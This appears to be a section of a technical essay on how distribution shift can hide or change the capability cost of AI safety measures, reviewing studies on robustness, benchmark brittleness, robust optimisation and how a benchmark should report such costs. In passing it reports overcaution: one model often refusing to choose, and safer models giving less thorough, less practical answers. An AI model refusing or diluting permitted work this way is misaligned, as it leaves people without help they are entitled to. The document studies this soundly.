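Averages can hide such reversals. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,800 models that read chest X-rays. Across all 71,433 X-rays from a new hospital system, the models' accuracy correlated at 0.86 with their accuracy at familiar hospitals. On a selected 55,000 of those X-rays, the correlation was −0.60. The researchers had searched for images that would reverse the correlation, but they checked the result on models not used in the search, and random selections kept the strong positive correlation. Models that did better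 overall did worse on patients with certain conditions of the lining around the lungs. The researchers found a similar subset, about half the data, in a collection of online comments that language models classified as toxic or harmless.

Even tests under shifted conditions may not predict performance when the shift gets slightly larger. Li, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, trained networks on handwritten digits with little or no noise, then tested them at ten noise levels. For each training method, the table shows results for the three models that did best at level 4.

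| Network and training method | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, CAD | 94.1% | 78.7% | 58.6% |
| Small network, Mixup | 93.2% | 84.1% | 69.2% |
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 97.4% | 84.0% | 54.8% |
| ResNet-50, SD | 97.8% | 92.4% | 76.5% |

CAD, Mixup and SD are methods meant to help networks cope with new conditions. In two comparisons, the results at level 4 gave no reason to expect the gaps at higher levels. In the small network, CAD was 0.9 points ahead of Mixup at level 4 but 5.4 points behind at level 5. In the larger network, SD and ordinary training were almost tied at level 4 but 22 points apart at level 6.

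### Recent tests on language models

Gaps between language models can grow or shrink when conditions change, much as in the probit example. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) tested four models, none of them current, on problems altered at five levels of severity.

| Model | Accuracy on original problems | Accuracy at level 5 |
|---|---|---|
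| o4-mini | 98% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 46% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 89% | 41% |
| Phi-4-mini | 72% | 41% |

The gap between the top two models grew from 4 points to 19, while the 17-point gap between the bottom two disappeared. Accuracy held up fairly well through level 4, then collapsed at level 5. Level 5 included questions with impossible premises, which every model nearly always got wrong, so the collapse may be due to a new kind of problem rather than a harder version of the same one.

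Much smaller changes can also affect comparisons. In *Brittlebench* (2026), a single change to the prompts, such as adding typos, altered the ranking of six openly available models in 63% of cases. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) tested 23 models on questions reworded without changing their meaning. Changing the vocabulary lowered scores for nearly all of the models, and larger models tended to lose more on MMLU, the test of general knowledge.

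These studies compare different models, not one model with and without a safety measure. But if rewording a question can reverse the ranking of two models, it could easily make a measured alignment tax of 1 point disappear or change sign.

Safety gains may not carry over to new conditions any more reliably than costs do. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) found that extra alignment training before a model's final training helped in favourable conditions, but that small amounts of conflicting data later in training could override what the model had learned. The main experiments used one fairly simple setting and few repeated runs.

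Newer models may be easier to predict in some respects. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) gave models choices such as a guaranteed number of tokens or an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. Models from 2026 generally changed their choices less than older ones when the wording or context changed, because they more often picked the option with the highest average payoff. Claude Opus 5, however, was more cautious and more sensitive to context, and Opus 5.5 often refused to choose. The researchers warn that choices between lotteries may not predict how models act as agents.

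### How large a shift a system can withstand

Several mathematical tools address uncertainty about future conditions, but each needs some information in advance. Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, ask the developer to name the largest acceptable average loss, y. They then calculate the smallest shift that would break this limit:

I_y(P) = min D_KL(Q‖P), over all distributions Q with an average loss of at least y.

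P is the distribution of the test data, and D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much Q differs from P. A larger I_y means a more stable system.

The safety measure that reduces capability by 1% in normal conditions and 60% in crises can look similar on average to one that reduces it by 1% and 20%. When crises make up 0.5% of cases, the average reductions are 1.3% and 1.1%. If the limit on the average reduction is 10%, the first measure exceeds it once crises pass about 15% of cases, and the second once they pass about 47%. Their stabilities are 0.39 and 1.82, respectively.

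This method only changes how often the situations in the data occur. If the data contain no crises, no change in frequencies can break the limit, and the measure appears infinitely stable. Calibrated thresholds for robots have the same weakness. Stability against large losses is also harder to estimate, because it depends on rare cases. For losses that follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1, halving the error takes about four times as much data when the limit is 2, but about sixteen times as much when it is 4.

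### Planning for a shift of unknown size

Distributionally robust optimisation starts from the size of the shift. The developer chooses a distance r and picks the system with the lowest average loss under the worst distribution within that distance of the training data. Robust satisficing starts from an acceptable loss τ. It picks the system for which

average loss under Q ≤ τ + k × (distance from the training data to Q)

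holds for every distribution Q with the smallest possible k, so that losses above τ grow slowly as conditions change.

Suppose system A has a loss of 1 + 10x when conditions shift by a distance x, and the more cautious system B has a loss of 3 + 2x. A is better for shifts below 0.25, and B is better for larger ones. Robust optimisation with r = 0.1 selects A. If the actual shift is 0.5, A's loss is 6, compared with 4 for B. Satisficing with τ = 3 selects B because its k is 2, compared with 10 for A. With τ = 2, it selects A, because B's loss is 3 even without a shift.

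The analysis by Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* favours robust optimisation when the developer knows the size of the shift but not its direction. Satisficing can do better when the developer knows the direction but greatly underestimates the size. In an inventory problem with rising demand, both methods ordered more stock early to avoid emergency purchases later. Satisficing had lower total costs when early stock was cheap and the developer had badly underestimated demand, but this advantage shrank as early stock became more expensive.

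Some shifts come from factors that nobody has recorded. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) derives limits on how badly a language model can perform for a given strength of these factors. A developer has to assume that strength or estimate it from correct answers collected in the new conditions.

### A model of calm and crisis

Poudel (2026), in *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift*, treats the world as switching between a calm state and a crisis state. If π is the share of crises in the training data and p is their share in future use, then

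future error − training error = (p − π) × (error in crisis − error in calm).

The same arithmetic applies to the capability lost to a safety measure. For the measure that reduces capability by 1% in ordinary cases and 60% in crises, an increase in crises from 0.5% to 20% of cases raises the average loss by 0.195 × 59, or 11.5 percentage points. To predict the average loss, the developer needs to know the loss in each kind of case and how common crises will be.

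Poudel tested the model on 25 years of data from ten stock indices, using programs that predicted whether each index would rise or fall the next day. When Poudel calculated the model's penalty for a changed mix of states from the actual share of future crises, the penalty had a correlation of 0.73 with the change in error. Some of this correlation is built in, because Poudel used the same crisis shares to calculate the change in error. When the penalty was calculated from training data alone, the correlation was 0.08, which is indistinguishable from zero. Crises were easy to recognise from market data, but their future frequency could not be predicted from past data.

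Poudel proves that a system trained only on data from calm periods can have extra error that no amount of such data would remove. This can happen when two kinds of crisis call for opposite responses but the calm periods before them look identical.

### What a benchmark would have to report

To show whether a safety measure reduces capability more when conditions change, a benchmark would have to report capability with and without the measure at several levels of change, with safety held fixed. The table gives an invented example, in which capability is the share of tasks completed.

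| Shift | Capability without the measure | Capability with it, same setting | Harm, same setting | Capability with it, harm held at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 89% | 1% | 89% |
| Mild | 80% | 79% | 3% | 76% |
| Strong | 60% | 59% | 9% | 40% |

If testers leave the setting unchanged, the measure lowers capability by 1 point at every level of shift, but it protects less as the shift grows. If they make the measure stricter to hold harm at 1%, the capability loss rises from 1 point to 4 and then 20. Both sets of figures are useful because an operator who doesn't notice the shift will leave the setting alone. To learn whether the tradeoff curve between safety and capability has become worse, testers would have to repeat the test with several safety methods and compare the best results.

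Holding safety fixed requires a consistent way to score it. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, combined the prompts and scoring methods of five safety benchmarks and applied them to 13 models. For one set of prompts, the benchmark's own scoring method rated 97% of answers unsafe, while the other four rated between 12% and 45% of the same answers unsafe. If testers changed the scoring method between levels of shift, they could create a false rise in the capability lost to safety or hide a real one.

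The score must also not reward a system for treating everything as dangerous. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found that a program that labels every case "unsafe" would score 0.69 on one agent-safety benchmark, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results.

Counting refusals can miss much of the loss in capability. Yoon and colleagues compared models with and without their refusal mechanism and found little difference in refusal rates on two of the three sets of harmless prompts. The safer models were still less helpful, mainly because their answers were less thorough and gave fewer practical details.

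The levels of shift should be close enough together to catch a sudden collapse. By the rule of three, showing that the rate of harm is below 1% requires at least 300 trials at each level, with no harm in any of them. Reporting results separately for different groups of cases would help expose reversals like the one in the chest X-rays and let users weight the groups themselves.

No published benchmark appears to combine all these features. Yoon and colleagues' comparison of languages comes closest, but languages don't form a scale from mild to severe shift, and the level of safety differed from one language to another. Adjusting each model to reach the same level of safety in every language would make the helpfulness losses directly comparable.
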